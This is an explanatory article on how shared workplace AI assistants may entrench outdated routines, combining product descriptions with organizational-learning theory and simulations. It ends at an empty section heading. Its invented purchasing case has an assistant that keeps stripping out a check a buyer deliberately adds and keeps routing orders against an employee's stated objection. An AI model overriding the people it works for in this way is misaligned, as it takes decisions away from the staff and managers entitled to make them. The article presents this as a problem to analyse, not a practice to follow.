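# Adaptive organizational AI assistants and the entrenchment of bad routines

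## How workplace assistants learn an organization's habits

An adaptive organizational assistant is an AI system that is shared across an organization and changes its behavior based on what it has stored or learned about how that organization works. By late 2026, companies including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI sold workplace assistants with at least some of these abilities. These assistants search a company's files and messages, keep notes from earlier work, follow the company's written procedures, and can carry out tasks such as routing a request or changing a sales record, so employees spend less time explaining the company to them. But some of an organization's habits are bad, and an assistant that has stored them may perpetuate them or impose them on people who want to work differently.

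In an invented but ordinary case, two departments at a manufacturer overspent, so the company required its finance controller to approve every purchase above $2,000. It has since installed purchasing software that blocks any order the budget cannot cover. The controller's approval now takes two days and catches nothing the software would have let through. But nearly all of the several hundred past orders available to the purchasing team's assistant include that approval, so the assistant sends each new order to the controller and drafts the covering note. One buyer tells her colleagues that the step is a waste of time, but the next morning the assistant still sends her orders to the controller. Companies already hand such work to software. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*, a help page for agents that colleagues share, lists routing procurement and approval requests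 among its example uses.

Two separate things may have gone wrong here. Entrenchment means that a practice becomes harder to replace even though a better one is available. Suppression of a preference means that the assistant overrides a member who wants something different. Suppose the buyer had never objected. Everyone likes the assistant, nobody remembers why the controller approves orders, and the step survives another five years. The company loses two days on every order, but the assistant hasn't overridden anyone's wishes. Suppose instead that the company abolishes the approval and the assistant adopts the change within a week. A second buyer wants to keep the controller's check for just one supplier, which has twice sent inflated invoices. Each time she adds the check, the assistant removes it, suppressing her preference even though the old practice was easy to replace.

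Someone who alleges entrenchment has to show that a better practice existed and that the organization would have reached it sooner without the assistant. An allegation of suppression requires evidence of what the members wanted, whether or not they were right. Overriding their wishes isn't always a fault, since companies often bind buyers to rules they dislike. The complaint is stronger when the assistant follows a stored habit and nobody with the authority to decide has made a decision.

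### What a routine is

The controller's approval is part of a routine, a recurring pattern of action by which several people in an organization get a task done. In *What Is Routine Dynamics?*, Feldman, Pentland and colleagues (2021) identify four features that distinguish routines, such as hiring, from other patterns of behavior, such as a handshake. Routines aim at a task, the order of the actions matters, people repeat them often enough to become familiar with them, and somebody usually tries to manage them, for instance with a written procedure.

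Organizations have good reasons to keep routines. Herbert Simon argued in 1947 that routines develop because they save time and attention. Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter added in 1982 that an organization stores knowledge in its routines and retains it by carrying them out, and that a routine can also work as a truce between members whose interests diverge. The purchasing team's approval step may be such a truce, which makes it harder to call outdated than the case first suggests. If the step ended a quarrel between finance and the departments, it may still be preventing conflict long after it stopped catching errors, and a log of orders would not show this.

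In James March and Herbert Simon's 1958 account, a routine is a fixed response to a defined stimulus, which simplifies choices because people no longer search for alternatives. Ending the search also makes a team less likely to notice a better method. Practice can make this worse, since a team with long experience of an inferior method may, for now, get better results from it than from a superior one that nobody has practiced. This is called a competency trap.

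Routines among people are less rigid than they may seem. Feldman and colleagues recount that participants in Feldman's fieldwork repaired a routine that had gone wrong, expanded it when new possibilities appeared, and tried to do better when results fell short of their ideals. Repetition itself produced change. Feldman and colleagues also insist that a written procedure is not the routine. In one study by the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, a filing task with seven clearly defined steps became complicated as soon as people carried it out, and they used their practical sense to make the result look as if they had followed the sequence.

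An assistant that learns from records may not detect when people depart from a routine. A buyer who phones the controller, gets a quick yes and files the form afterwards leaves much the same record as one who waits two days for approval. The assistant may therefore learn a stricter routine than the one people follow. Once it performs the steps itself, people have less room for the small departures through which the routine used to change. This is an inference from studies of people, many of them ethnographic and all done before such assistants existed. The studies give reason to look for the effect but do not measure its size.

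### Four ways an assistant takes on a habit

The assistant can learn the approval step through retrieval, agent memory, written instructions or further training. What happens when the company drops the step depends a good deal on how the assistant learned it.

Retrieval is the simplest way for an assistant to pick up an organization's habits. When a buyer asks who has to approve a $3,000 order, the system compares the meaning of her question with an index of the company's documents and messages. It selects a limited set of passages that she has permission to read and passes them to the language model, which writes an answer. *A closer look at Work IQ* (Patton, 2026) describes this process in Microsoft's Copilot, where a layer called Work IQ connects the assistant to a customer's email, meetings, chats and files. The model itself doesn't change. The habit is recorded in the company's files,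 so anyone who can edit those files can alter it.

Hardly anyone goes back to edit old email, so when a rule changes, the old messages remain alongside the new one. In *Google's company memory is personal*, Reynar (2026) describes a search that returns both the thread where a team chose a reviewer and an older thread naming someone else. Both match the question, and neither is marked to show which decision is current. Reynar's company sells a rival product, which gives him a reason to emphasize the problem, but the problem does not depend on whose product is better. He does not report how often it occurs.

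Agent memory consists of records that an AI agent keeps outside its model weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how the model responds) and retrieves for later tasks. Some records come from explicit requests. In Google Cloud's *Configure personalization and memory*, for example, a user asks the agent to remember that a named colleague should review all new proposals for a certain project. The software infers other records from past conversations. Either way, the memory holds a short statement, such as "orders above $2,000 go to the controller", without the circumstances that led to it.

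When a practice changes, an explicit entry usually stays in memory until someone removes it. Microsoft keeps a saved memory until the user deletes it, even if the user deletes the conversation it came from. Copilot may update or discard older details that it inferred from chat history, so continued use can correct them. But an inferred detail can also be wrong from the start, and such errors can carry over into later tasks.

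The third route is a file of instructions. For example, someone writes down how the team handles purchases, and the assistant loads the text whenever a purchase comes up. Vendors often call such a file a skill. Microsoft's *The End of Starting Over* (2026) defines skills as organizational knowledge turned into reusable instructions, in contrast to memory, which concerns the individual user. This route is the easiest of the four to inspect. In OpenAI's shared agents, anyone who can chat with an agent can also view its instructions. Only the owner and invited editors can change them, and editors can restore an earlier version.

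If the company drops the approval, however, someone has to know that the text file exists and find the line to change. *Microsoft Wants to Run the Agentic Enterprise* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports that Microsoft's new business plugins let teams inherit guidance from above and extend it for their own situations. A change at the top could then reach every team at once, but a team that had written the approval into its own extension might well keep applying it.

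Further training, by contrast, alters the model's weights. A company could train a model on thousands of its past orders until the model routed new ones to the controller without looking anything up. The habit would then be stored as small adjustments to a great many weights, so a buyer could not find it written as a rule in the model. Only the people who choose the training data and run the training could change it. If the practice changed, they would have to train the model again on new examples, or add a written instruction and test whether it outweighs the trained tendency.

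Vendors' assurances address this route more directly than the other three. OpenAI, for example, excludes business customers' data from training by default. Such a promise covers only the vendor's own models, however, and customers can still train models for themselves. According to Hinchcliffe, Microsoft's Foundry platform lets customers observe how an agent behaves in daily use and apply the results to refine its configuration or train models that support it.

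### What the products stored in late 2026

An assistant can pass one team member's habits on to another only if they share a memory store. If a buyer has her own store and the assistant remembers that she likes short covering notes, only her notes get shorter. With a shared store, whatever she teaches the assistant also affects her colleagues' work, and whatever they taught it earlier affects hers. For each product, it helps to ask whose work feeds the store and whose results depend on it.

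Microsoft Copilot stores its memory of each user in a hidden folder in that user's mailbox. Topedia Blog's *Microsoft Copilot now uses work content for Enhanced Personalization* (2026) reported that Microsoft extended this memory for premium users in October 2026. Copilot now draws on their Teams chats, Outlook email and meeting transcripts unless an administrator or the user has switched the feature off. What it learns from this content stays with that user. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026), a shared agent keeps a separate memory for each person who runs it in ChatGPT, but one memory per channel when a team uses it in Slack, the workplace messaging service.

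| Store | What feeds it | Whose results it affects | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Enterprise Memory (Google) | One user's conversations, saved facts and connected mail, calendar and documents | That user's | Google Cloud |
| Gemini Enterprise Projects (Google) | Files and notes that team members add by hand | The team's | Reynar |
| Copilot memory (Microsoft) | One user's instructions, chats and work messages | That user's | Microsoft; Topedia Blog |
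| Business plugins (Microsoft) | Guidance for specific scenarios | Those of every team that inherits it | Hinchcliffe |
| Workspace agent memory in ChatGPT (OpenAI) | One user's sessions with the agent | That user's | OpenAI |
| Workspace agent memory in Slack (OpenAI) | Use of the agent in one channel | Those of everyone who uses it there | OpenAI |
| Workspace agent instructions and files (OpenAI) | The owner and invited editors | Those of everyone who uses the agent | OpenAI |

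Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, added memory to its Team and Enterprise plans in September 2025, with a separate memory for each project. A month later it introduced Skills, which are folders of instructions and other material that Claude loads when a task calls for them. These launch features resemble the arrangements in the table, but they are more than a year old and are weak evidence of what Claude stored by late 2026. Offices also use Anthropic's models through Copilot, where employees can choose between models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite* (Spataro, 2026). The memory and skills belong to Copilot, so switching models does not change a company's stored habits.

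In these products, what the software learns automatically mostly stays with one person, while people mostly have to fill a team's shared store by hand. The assistant in the purchasing case infers a habit from everybody's orders and applies it to everybody, so it resembles the standard products less than their marketing might suggest. The clearest exception to this pattern is OpenAI's agent in a Slack channel, whose memory is shared and builds up through use. Microsoft appears to have another, at least in part. Patton describes a layer of glossaries and concept maps that capture procedural knowledge about the whole business from a customer's existing workflows in its business applications.

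Companies can also build assistants with shared memory themselves. *Google Cloud expands Gemini enterprise agent controls* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Memory Bank, Google's memory store for custom agents, became generally available in July 2026. In Google Cloud's *Set up Memory Bank*, permission to read, write and generate memories goes to service accounts, which belong to software rather than people. How widely memories are shared then depends largely on how the company's developers divide the store.

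The products were also moving toward shared work. Hinchcliffe describes Microsoft's Autopilot as an agent with its own identity and memory that can run recurring work, and Spataro gives November 17, 2026, as the start of its release to customers in an early-access program. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) announced agents that take on ongoing responsibilities, and Holt (2026), in *ChatGPT Space is a shared hub for work projects*, reported on a common area for projects and personal agents. An agent with ongoing duties to a team has more opportunity to keep the team's habits than a chatbot that only responds to one person's questions.

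With personal memory, bad routines can still become entrenched, but separately in each employee's assistant. Google's sample entry about the proposal reviewer, for example, is a rule for a whole team stored in one person's memory. Reynar points out that if the reviewer changes, the person who saved the rule has to remember to delete it, and so does anyone whose memory picked up a copy. Until they do, one colleague's assistant follows the old rule while another's searches the files and may find either the old rule or the new one. Habits can also come from outside the company. OpenAI's *Memory FAQ (Business Version)* confirms that an employee who merges a personal ChatGPT account into the company's workspace brings the old memories along. Habits can also spread between colleagues through shared files. If the buyer's assistant uses her private memory to draft a purchasing guide and she saves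 it to a shared folder, everyone's assistant can then retrieve it.

All of this comes from makers' descriptions of their own designs and a few outside reports, and the details change from month to month. These sources can show that a shared memory exists and who it serves, but they include no observed case in which a company kept a practice after it stopped being useful because an assistant had stored it.

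### The feedback loop

The larger worry is that, over time, the assistant's recommendations will be based partly on records it helped to produce. The assistant recommends what is in the store of past work, people follow the recommendation, and the result goes into the store as new past work, which the assistant draws on for its next recommendation.

Suppose, for illustration, that the purchasing team's records hold 100 orders, and only 60 have the controller's approval because buyers had begun to skip that step. The assistant recommends whatever most of the records show, and buyers follow its recommendation 90 percent of the time. Of the next 100 orders, 90 have the approval, so the share in the records rises from 60 percent to 75 percent. It reaches 80 percent after another 100 orders and 82.5 percent after 100 more. The share can rise this way without anyone's opinion of the approval step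 changing, though an outsider reading the records would conclude that the team was growing more attached to it. None of the 300 new orders records whether the approval caught an error.

If only 40 of the first 100 orders had carried the approval, the assistant would have recommended skipping it, and the share with approval would have fallen to 25 percent after the next 100. The loop reinforces whichever practice has more records when it starts. In most organizations that is the older practice, which has had longer to accumulate them, but a bad new habit that got an early lead in a shared store would be reinforced just as much.

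Vendors present parts of this loop as a selling point. OpenAI tells customers that its shared agents "improve over time as teams use them", and a news report, *ChatGPT workspace agents launch for business teams*, says that an agent retains the corrections a team gives it in conversation and applies them in future runs. If the objecting buyer tells the agent in the team's Slack channel to stop sending orders to the controller, and the correction holds, the step may disappear for everyone who uses the agent there. A colleague who likes the step could restore it the same way, or one careless remark could change how the whole channel buys its parts.

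Product documentation cannot show how strong the loop is in a real company. The assistant might not copy what it retrieves, buyers might ignore its suggestions more often than one time in ten, or the system might mark the orders it shaped and give them less weight. The loop also depends on what the company measures. Foundry's tools, as Hinchcliffe describes them, let a customer define its own evaluations and use them to improve an agent. If the purchasing team scores the agent on how closely it matches past orders, the agent will score better every time it includes the controller's approval. Scoring it on late deliveries and overspending would at least give the team a chance to find out that the approval no longer helps.

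## Management theory on why organizations keep inferior routines

Companies kept bad routines long before they used software to store them, and management scholars have offered explanations since at least the 1980s. The best-known explanations do not assume that people are lazy or foolish. People who learn sensibly from experience can still settle on a practice that is worse than another available to them. None of this research involves AI assistants, so it can be used to form hypotheses about how an assistant might deepen or loosen entrenchment, but not as evidence that one has done so.

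### The competency trap

Levitt and March (1988) argue in *Organizational Learning* that organizations learn by turning their conclusions about past events into routines. A routine, like an assistant's saved memory, preserves the conclusion but not the events that led to it. A buyer who joins after an approval rule was adopted can therefore apply the rule but cannot tell whether the reason for it still holds.

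Organizations also get better at whatever they repeat. Research on aircraft production before and during the Second World War found that the direct labor cost of an airframe fell as the number already built rose, and later studies found similar curves for many other products. An organization therefore learns which procedure to use by comparing results, while also getting better at each procedure through practice. The comparison favors the familiar procedure because the team has practiced it more. Each time the team chooses that procedure, it gets better at it and practices the alternative less, which makes the competency trap harder to escape.

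An invented example shows how an assistant could make this trap harder to escape. Suppose a purchasing team collects quotes for every order (practice A) but could negotiate yearly contracts with its main suppliers and order against those (practice B). Let the performance of a practice after n uses be c(1 − 0.6 × 0.9ⁿ), where c is its ceiling, the best it can ever do. A new practice starts at 40 percent of its ceiling, and each use closes a tenth of the remaining gap. Practice A has a ceiling of 70, and after 20 uses the team has reached about 65, where it stays. Practice B has a ceiling of 100 but starts at 40.

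If the team switches, B overtakes A after six uses. By then the team has scored about 70 points less than if it had kept A, and it doesn't make up the difference until the thirteenth use. A manager who reviews the change after three uses sees B scoring 56 and has an apparently good reason to cancel it.

An assistant that has seen only A would find quotes faster and draft better requests, raising A's ceiling from 70 to 84 and its current level to about 78. B would be no worse than before, but it would now need ten uses to overtake A. The loss before then would grow to about 170 points, and the team would not recover it until the twenty-sixth use.

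| Case | Level of A | Uses before B overtakes A | Points lost by then | Use that repays the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 65 | 6 | 70 | 13th |
| Assistant improves only A | 78 | 10 | 170 | 26th |
| Assistant raises both ceilings by a fifth | 78 | 6 | 85 | 13th |
| Assistant improves A and doubles the speed of learning B | 78 | 5 | 91 | 13th |
| Assistant improves A and triples the speed of learning B | 78 | 3 | 65 | 9th |

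The numbers and the formula are illustrative, but the table shows that the direction of the effect depends on what the assistant helps with. If it speeds up the learning of B enough, the effect reverses, and the team escapes the trap sooner and with smaller losses than it would have without an assistant. This agrees with Levitt and March's point that fast learning within a new routine lowers the risk of a trap, while settling quickly on one of several routines raises it. An assistant whose underlying model already contains information about how supplier contracts usually work might well help with B from the first day, whereas one that draws only on the team's own records would have no information about B.

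Levitt and March expect an existing routine to give way when a new one is much better. In the example, B would beat A on its first use if B's ceiling were above about 162, but that threshold rises to about 195 once the assistant has improved A. Competency traps are therefore mostly a danger for moderate improvements, which are also the ones a company is least likely to notice it has missed.

The controller's approval is a poor example of the trap, since nobody needs practice to skip a step. It better fits what Levitt and March call superstitious learning, in which people feel sure they have learned what works but have the causes wrong. An organization that nearly always succeeds credits whatever it habitually does. Since the company installed its purchasing software, no department has overspent, and the controller has approved nearly every order. Anyone who reads those records could conclude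 that the approval prevents overspending. Only orders that skipped approval could show otherwise, and an assistant that sends every order to the controller keeps such orders from accumulating.

### March's model of mutual learning

March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, described the wider problem as a trade-off between exploitation, which is using and refining practices the organization already knows, and exploration, which is trying practices whose results are not yet known. An organization that only explores keeps experimenting without getting good at anything, while one that only exploits settles at a stable level of performance below the best it could reach. Exploitation brings returns sooner, more reliably and closer to the people who did the work, so organizations learn from experience to explore less.

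March built a computer simulation to study how this happens inside an organization. In the simulation, reality has 30 dimensions, each with a value of 1 or −1, like the answers to yes-or-no questions about how the world works. Each of the 50 members holds a belief of 1, −1, or 0 (no opinion) on every question, and these beliefs are random at the start. The organization also has a code, a set of shared beliefs that influences members' beliefs and changes in response to them. The code starts at 0 on every question.

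In each period of March's model, members and the code learn from each other. Where the code contains a belief that differs from a member's, the member adopts the code's belief with probability p₁, the socialization rate. The code learns from the majority view, on each question, of the members whose beliefs match reality better than the code does. If the code differs from that majority, it changes with probability 1 − (1 − p₂)ᵏ, where p₂ is the code's learning rate and k is the number of these members who differ from the code minus the number who agree with it. If p₂ is 0.5, the code has a 50 percent chance of changing when k is 1 and an 87.5 percent chance when k is 3.

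Nobody in the model observes reality. Members who happen to be right improve the code, and everyone else learns their beliefs from it, along with its mistakes.

March ran each combination of settings 80 times. When the membership was fixed and reality did not change, the members' beliefs always ended up matching the code on every question, right or wrong, after which nothing could change. Faster learning brought this agreement sooner, but the organization ended with less knowledge, on average, when members adopted the code quickly than when they adopted it slowly. The best results by far came when the code learned quickly from members who adopted it slowly.

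The code can learn only from people who differ from it, and fast socialization gives it almost no time to do so. If p₁ is 0.9, a member who is right about a question on which the code is wrong has a one in ten chance of still holding her view after one period and a one in a hundred chance after two. If p₁ is 0.1, she has a 59 percent chance of still holding it after five periods. Conforming is good for each member's own score because the code is usually more accurate than the average member, but as members conform, the organization runs out of people who could correct the code.

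March also mixed fast learners (p₁ of 0.9) with slow ones (0.1). Whatever the average rate, a mixed organization ended up knowing more than one in which everyone learned at that average. Most of this benefit came from the slow learners but went to the fast ones, so people who choose their own pace have little reason to learn slowly, even though the organization needs some slow learners.

Newcomers help in much the same way. March gave each member a chance of leaving in every period and filled each vacancy with someone whose beliefs were random. Moderate turnover made the code more accurate after 20 periods if members adopted it quickly, but turnover made it less accurate if they adopted it slowly. Recruits knew less, on average, than the members they replaced. But the code already contained most of what those members knew, and recruits were occasionally right where it was wrong. March notes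 that this benefit would shrink if the organization hired people whose beliefs already matched the code.

His last variation is the most relevant to outdated routines. He gave each dimension of reality a 2 percent chance of reversing in each period, so roughly one dimension changed every other period. Without turnover, the code's accuracy rose for a while and then fell to the level of chance, because by then nobody disagreed with the code. With 10 percent turnover each period, the code stayed moderately accurate throughout.

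Rodan's *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited* (2005) worked from March's original program. With very little turnover, faster socialization lowered the organization's knowledge, as March had reported. Once turnover passed about 3 percent per period in a stable environment, or 10 percent in a changing one, faster socialization raised it. Fast socialization does harm by reducing variety, so an organization with a steady supply of new views can teach its members quickly without that harm. A period in these models has no fixed length, so the percentages cannot be converted into a company's yearly staff turnover.

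### Fitting the model to a shared assistant

Like March's code, a shared assistant takes in what members do and guides what they do next. Each part of March's model partly fits the assistant.

| March's model | The purchasing assistant | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | Which purchasing practices work | Buyers see some results for themselves, while March's members see none |
| Members' beliefs | What each buyer thinks of a step | Buyers also have preferences, which are neither correct nor incorrect |
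| Organizational code | Stored records, memory and instructions | A manager can edit an instruction overnight, while March's code changes only by learning from members |
| Socialization rate (p₁) | How readily buyers follow the assistant | A buyer can comply without changing her mind |
| The code's learning rate (p₂) | How quickly the assistant takes up what buyers do | The assistant may learn from the most active buyers instead of the best informed |
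| Turnover | Buyers who leave and join | The assistant can draft a newcomer's orders from her first day |
| Changes in reality | New software, suppliers and rules | The company often knows about the change and can announce it |

The most serious mismatch is in whom the code learns from. March's code copies only members who are more accurate than it is, which requires somebody to know who is accurate. An assistant that learns from order records mostly learns the habits of whoever places the most orders. Rodan tested a similar criterion, length of service, which differs from order volume but also doesn't measure accuracy. In a stable environment, letting seniority decide who shaped the code did little harm at first, because long-serving members had absorbed a fairly accurate code. In a changing environment, the organization learned steadily less the more it relied on seniority. When seniority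 was the only criterion, the organization learned nothing even in a stable environment.

The gap between complying and believing could help or hurt the company. In March's model, members who adopt the code permanently lose their old belief. The objecting buyer, by contrast, still thinks the approval is a waste of time after the assistant has sent a hundred of her orders to the controller, so a manager who asked her could still learn from her. But her objection doesn't appear in the orders, so it won't influence an assistant that learns only from them.

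Rodan also let members experiment, which March had not, by replacing beliefs at random under various restrictions. The organization benefited most when members could experiment on any question, provided they did not do it too much. When they could experiment only on questions where the code had no position, the gains were slight at best, and not noticeable under fast socialization. In one of those runs, the rule allowed about one in 150 attempted experiments. An assistant that lets buyers improvise only where it has no stored rule would work in much the same way. Buyers would nominally have plenty of freedom, but almost none to depart from established practices that might be wrong.

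March's model has little bearing on whether an assistant overrides people. Its members have beliefs but no wishes, and they all face the same reality, so adopting a correct code never harms anyone. The model has no one like the buyer who wants the controller's check for one supplier with a history of inflated invoices. Her exception may be justified even if the general rule works for every other supplier.

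The model's fame is also weaker support than it may seem. Wilden, Hohberger and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting James March (1991)*, found that 3,949 journal articles had cited March's paper by 2016, but few scholars had extended his simulation. Most of the research borrowed the terms "exploration" and "exploitation" and applied them to innovation and company performance. The simulation shows that fast conformity can lower an organization's knowledge under stated assumptions, but not how often real companies meet those assumptions or what happens in later models that add a learning machine.

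### The myopia of learning

A company can also learn well and still miss what matters, because its experience covers so little. Levinthal and March (1993), in *The Myopia of Learning*, argue that learning from experience favors the near future over the distant one, the learner's own surroundings over the larger system, and successes over failures. The purchasing team's records would have all three biases. They show that an order went through, but not how a week's delay affected the factory floor or what a different arrangement would be worth in two years. Orders that buyers abandoned because approval took too long may not appear at all.

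Levinthal and March's best-known example is Ford, which became extremely efficient at making the Model T. When the company moved to the Model A, it had to shut the factory for a long time. Levinthal and March call this pattern a success trap, in which the better an organization gets at something, the more it gives up by trying anything else.

Part of their argument is that learning at one level of an organization can take the place of learning at another, which applies particularly strongly to assistants. If a defense manufacturer's sales managers respond to a shrinking military budget at home by finding customers abroad, its directors feel less pressure to ask whether the company should make something else. An assistant could similarly reduce the pressure to question the controller's approval. It might learn to submit orders two days early, group them so that the controller reads fewer notes,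 and remind him on the mornings when he tends to forget. The delay would stop causing problems and buyers would stop complaining, so nobody would have a reason to ask what the approval was for, and a useless step would become entrenched because the assistant handled it well.

Levinthal and March also observe that some of an organization's exploration comes from inefficiency. People forget past lessons or fail to pass on a solution, so somebody tries something new. Most of these accidental experiments are foolish, but occasionally one contains a good idea. A shared assistant with a dependable memory would reduce the waste, but it would also prevent many of these experiments.

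An organization can also fall into the opposite trap by expecting too much too soon. Most new ideas are bad, and even good ones tend to perform poorly until people have practiced them. An impatient organization can drop each new practice before learning it, fail again with the next, and never get good at any. An assistant that held everyone to one method for a year would help such an organization. Levinthal and March think too little exploration is the more common problem, but they argue this from theory and examples, not from a count of cases.

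The harm from keeping an inferior routine depends on what the company needs. Experience makes results more reliable as well as better on average, and March expected that computers would often improve reliability more than average results. Greater reliability helps a company avoid finishing last, but it can hurt one that needs to finish first among many rivals, because the winner of a large field has usually done something unusual that happened to work. Reliability can be enough for a purchasing department but may not be for a team that designs new products.

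### The card-game experiments

Researchers have tested in the laboratory whether people carry a practiced routine into situations it does not suit. Many used a card game devised by Michael Cohen and Paul Bacdayan, which takes only a few minutes to explain but makes two people develop a joint routine.

The game has six cards, the 2, 3 and 4 of hearts and of clubs, and two players must get the 2 of hearts into a target space. Each player sees only the card in hand, the card in the target and one other face-up card. One player may swap a card into the target only if it matches the color of the card already there, and the other only if it matches the number. When the 4 of clubs is in the target, there are two short routes. The color player can put down the 2 of clubs, after which the number player puts down the 2 of hearts, or the number player can put down the 4 of hearts, after which the color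 player puts down the 2 of hearts. The players cannot tell each other which route they plan to take, and which one is quicker depends on the deal.

In the original experiment, reported in *Organizational Routines Are Stored as Procedural Memory* (Cohen and Bacdayan, 1994), pairs of players developed interlocking patterns of moves with the main features of organizational routines. Cohen and Bacdayan argue that each player stores part of the pattern in procedural memory, the fairly automatic memory for how to do things, which is hard to put into words. This would explain why routines are fast and reliable, and why people sometimes apply them automatically in situations they do not suit.

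Egidi (1995), in *Routines, Hierarchies of Problems, Procedural Behaviour*, repeated the experiment with 32 pairs playing the same 40 hands and found much less rigidity than this might suggest. Only a minority of pairs stuck to one route. On the hands that allowed both routes, most pairs used each about half the time, depending on the cards they could see. When the color player already held the 2 of clubs, 95 percent of pairs took the route that begins with that card. The few rigid pairs made more mistakes than the flexible ones.

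Rigidity was easier to see among people who had practiced on one kind of problem. In *Target-the-Two*, Attanasi, Egidi and Manzoni (2022) had 480 visitors to a folk-music festival in southern Italy play a one-person version of the game on tablets. The same strategy was always best in the first 16 hands, but only about half the time in the last 16, which were dealt at random. A number of players kept using it even when the other strategy was better, including some who had mastered the first part. They played alone, so difficulty coordinating with a partner cannot explain why they persisted. Attanasi and colleagues also cite earlier experiments, including one by Egidi and Narduzzo (1997), in which pairs who played repeatedly learned at least one strategy together and grew familiar with it.

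Egidi's pairs played a mixture of deals from the start, while the festival players' first 16 deals all rewarded the same approach. This may be why their behavior differed, although the experiments differed in other ways too. If so, the variety of cases matters more than the amount of practice. The purchasing team's store contains several hundred orders, nearly all of which went to the controller, so it looks more like the festival's first 16 deals. But the festival players were people, so the comparison doesn't show that software given uniform examples would behave as they did.

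Sticking to the familiar strategy helped festival players who had not mastered the first part, because they played faster and their results varied less. Among players who had mastered it, those who explored needed fewer moves but took longer, and they performed about as well overall as those who kept to the familiar strategy. An assistant that steers everyone toward the usual method might therefore help newcomers a good deal but do little for experienced staff.

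Wollersheim and Heimeriks (2016), in *Dynamic Capabilities and Their Characteristic Qualities*, studied how groups get out of a routine. Pairs drawn from 168 participants developed a routine in an extended version of the game, then had to swap roles without warning. Groups in the condition meant to give them a strong ability to adapt chose more suitable sequences of moves than the other groups. They also acted with more deliberation, which takes attention that a workplace assistant is supposed to save. Real routines are probably harder to leave than those in the experiment, because the players had no colleagues to offend, no truce between departments to preserve and no disagreement about the aim of the game. Real routines are probably easier to leave in another respect, since people at work can talk to each other.

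### Routines as a source of change

In Martha Feldman's fieldwork, people changed a routine by repeating it, which is evidence against the idea that a routine persists until something disturbs it. *Beyond Routines as Things* (Feldman, Pentland and colleagues, 2016) adds that stability takes work, and that doing the same thing again can be harder than doing something different. In one study it discusses, an organization introduced enterprise-wide controls, and people responded with a wide range of unplanned local adaptations.

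In *Inertia in Routines*, Yi, Knudsen and Becker (2016) treat inertia as a hidden source of variation in organizations. Suppose the purchasing team drops its approvals in a week, but the warehouse takes a year to change how it receives goods. The company spends that year trying out a mix of new and old routines that nobody designed, and some such mixes will turn out better than the plan. An assistant that updated every department at once would spare the company the confusion, but the company would never discover those better combinations.

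These arguments rule out the crude version of lock-in, in which routines are rigid. They are weaker objections to the competency trap, because a routine can change constantly without getting closer to a better one. According to Feldman and colleagues, people may keep a variation because it is more effective, easier, more familiar or more fun. Most small variations are improvements to the practice people already have. In the earlier example, a team that keeps finding better ways to collect quotes raises the best performance practice A can reach, which makes the yearly contracts look worse by comparison. This kind of change is a form of exploitation and can deepen the trap.

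An assistant that makes it harder for people to depart slightly from a routine can also destroy information. Feldman and colleagues report that when intensive-care doctors hand over patients, giving information out of the usual order can signal that a case needs a longer conversation. Software that put every handover into the standard order would make the record tidier but remove that signal. An assistant could instead record who departed from the usual steps and what happened, which most workplaces never write down.

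Visible change is therefore poor evidence of whether a routine is entrenched. The purchasing team might revise its routine every month and still be in a trap. Better evidence is whether the team ever used a different practice long enough to get good at it.

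## Simulations of organizations that learn together with machines

March's model contains people and a shared code, but no machine that learns for itself. Since 2021, researchers have added such machines, and others have modeled how assistance changes what people can still do without it. In some models, machines keep an organization from settling on inferior practices, while in others they help trap it there. Most of this conflict comes from a few assumptions, so each result's relevance to a shared workplace assistant depends on which assumption drives it and whether the assistant would meet that assumption.

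A simulation shows what follows from its rules. *Exact solutions of the simplified March model for organizational learning* (2024) simplifies March's model enough to solve some cases with equations, and the solutions agree well with simulation runs. Such a check makes it less likely that a result comes from the way the program was written, but it cannot show that companies follow the model's rules. None of the models below uses records from a company with an adaptive organizational assistant.

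### Machine learners inside March's organization

*Coordinating Human and Machine Learning for Effective Organizational Learning* (Sturm, Gerlach and colleagues, 2021) added machines as learners alongside people in March's simulated organization. According to *Multi-agent modeling and analysis of the knowledge learning of a human-machine hybrid* (Zhang, 2023), the machines take in knowledge from people, learn independently, and add the results to the organization's shared knowledge, which people then use.

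This could let an organization keep learning after everybody agrees, whereas March's stopped at that point unless newcomers arrived. Suppose all the buyers at the manufacturer believe that local suppliers deliver faster. A machine's analysis of delivery dates might show that they don't, and that finding could enter the shared knowledge even though no buyer had doubted the belief.

In this model, as Zhang explains, "exploration" means only that a person is slow to adopt the organization's beliefs, and "exploitation" means that she adopts them quickly.

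Sturm and colleagues found that organizations had less need for such people when their machines had a high initial learning capability, meaning they learned well as first set up. Members could conform at the pace they preferred, because the machines took over some of the exploring. This suggests that an organization with good machines can do without the dissent of the buyer who objects to the controller's approval, but it gives no reason to think that she is mistaken or would be content to conform.

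People in the model can also adjust the machines, a process Sturm and colleagues call reconfiguration. According to the summary of results in Sturm (2023), *Exploring Human and Artificial Intelligence Collaboration and Its Impact on Organizational Performance*, the value of more adjustment depended on both the machines and the people.

| Machines' initial learning capability | If people conform quickly | If people conform slowly |
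|---|---|---|
| Low | More adjustment helps, but by less and less | More adjustment helps, and by more and more |
| High | The effect of adjustment weakens as it intensifies | Adjustment helps up to a point, then does harm |

Too much adjustment does harm when capable machines work with people who are slow to conform. One plausible reason is that these people hold more mistaken beliefs and pass them on to a good machine if they adjust it constantly. Sturm and colleagues still conclude that an organization needs at least moderate adjustment to reach a high level of knowledge. They add that adjusting the machines requires people who understand the problem itself, so a company cannot leave it to the IT department. In the purchasing case, that would mean involving buyers and the controller, who know what the approval was for.

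The results for turbulent environments, where the facts keep changing, bear most directly on outdated routines. In these environments, organizations learned effectively only when people explored and the organization quickly codified what its knowledgeable members believed. The more turbulent the environment, the more the organization gained from machines with a high initial learning capability. March's simulated organization needed a steady supply of newcomers to keep up with change. Sturm and colleagues suggest that knowledge created by machines can reduce the need for drastic measures such as forcing people out to make room for newcomers, provided the company invests heavily in setting up the machines and coordinates them well with its staff.

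This is the strongest theoretical case for an adaptive assistant as a remedy for entrenchment, but it depends on the machines quickly spreading the correct beliefs of knowledgeable people. The purchasing assistant cannot identify those people, so rapid codification would spread an outdated practice just as fast.

### What a company loses when machines replace people

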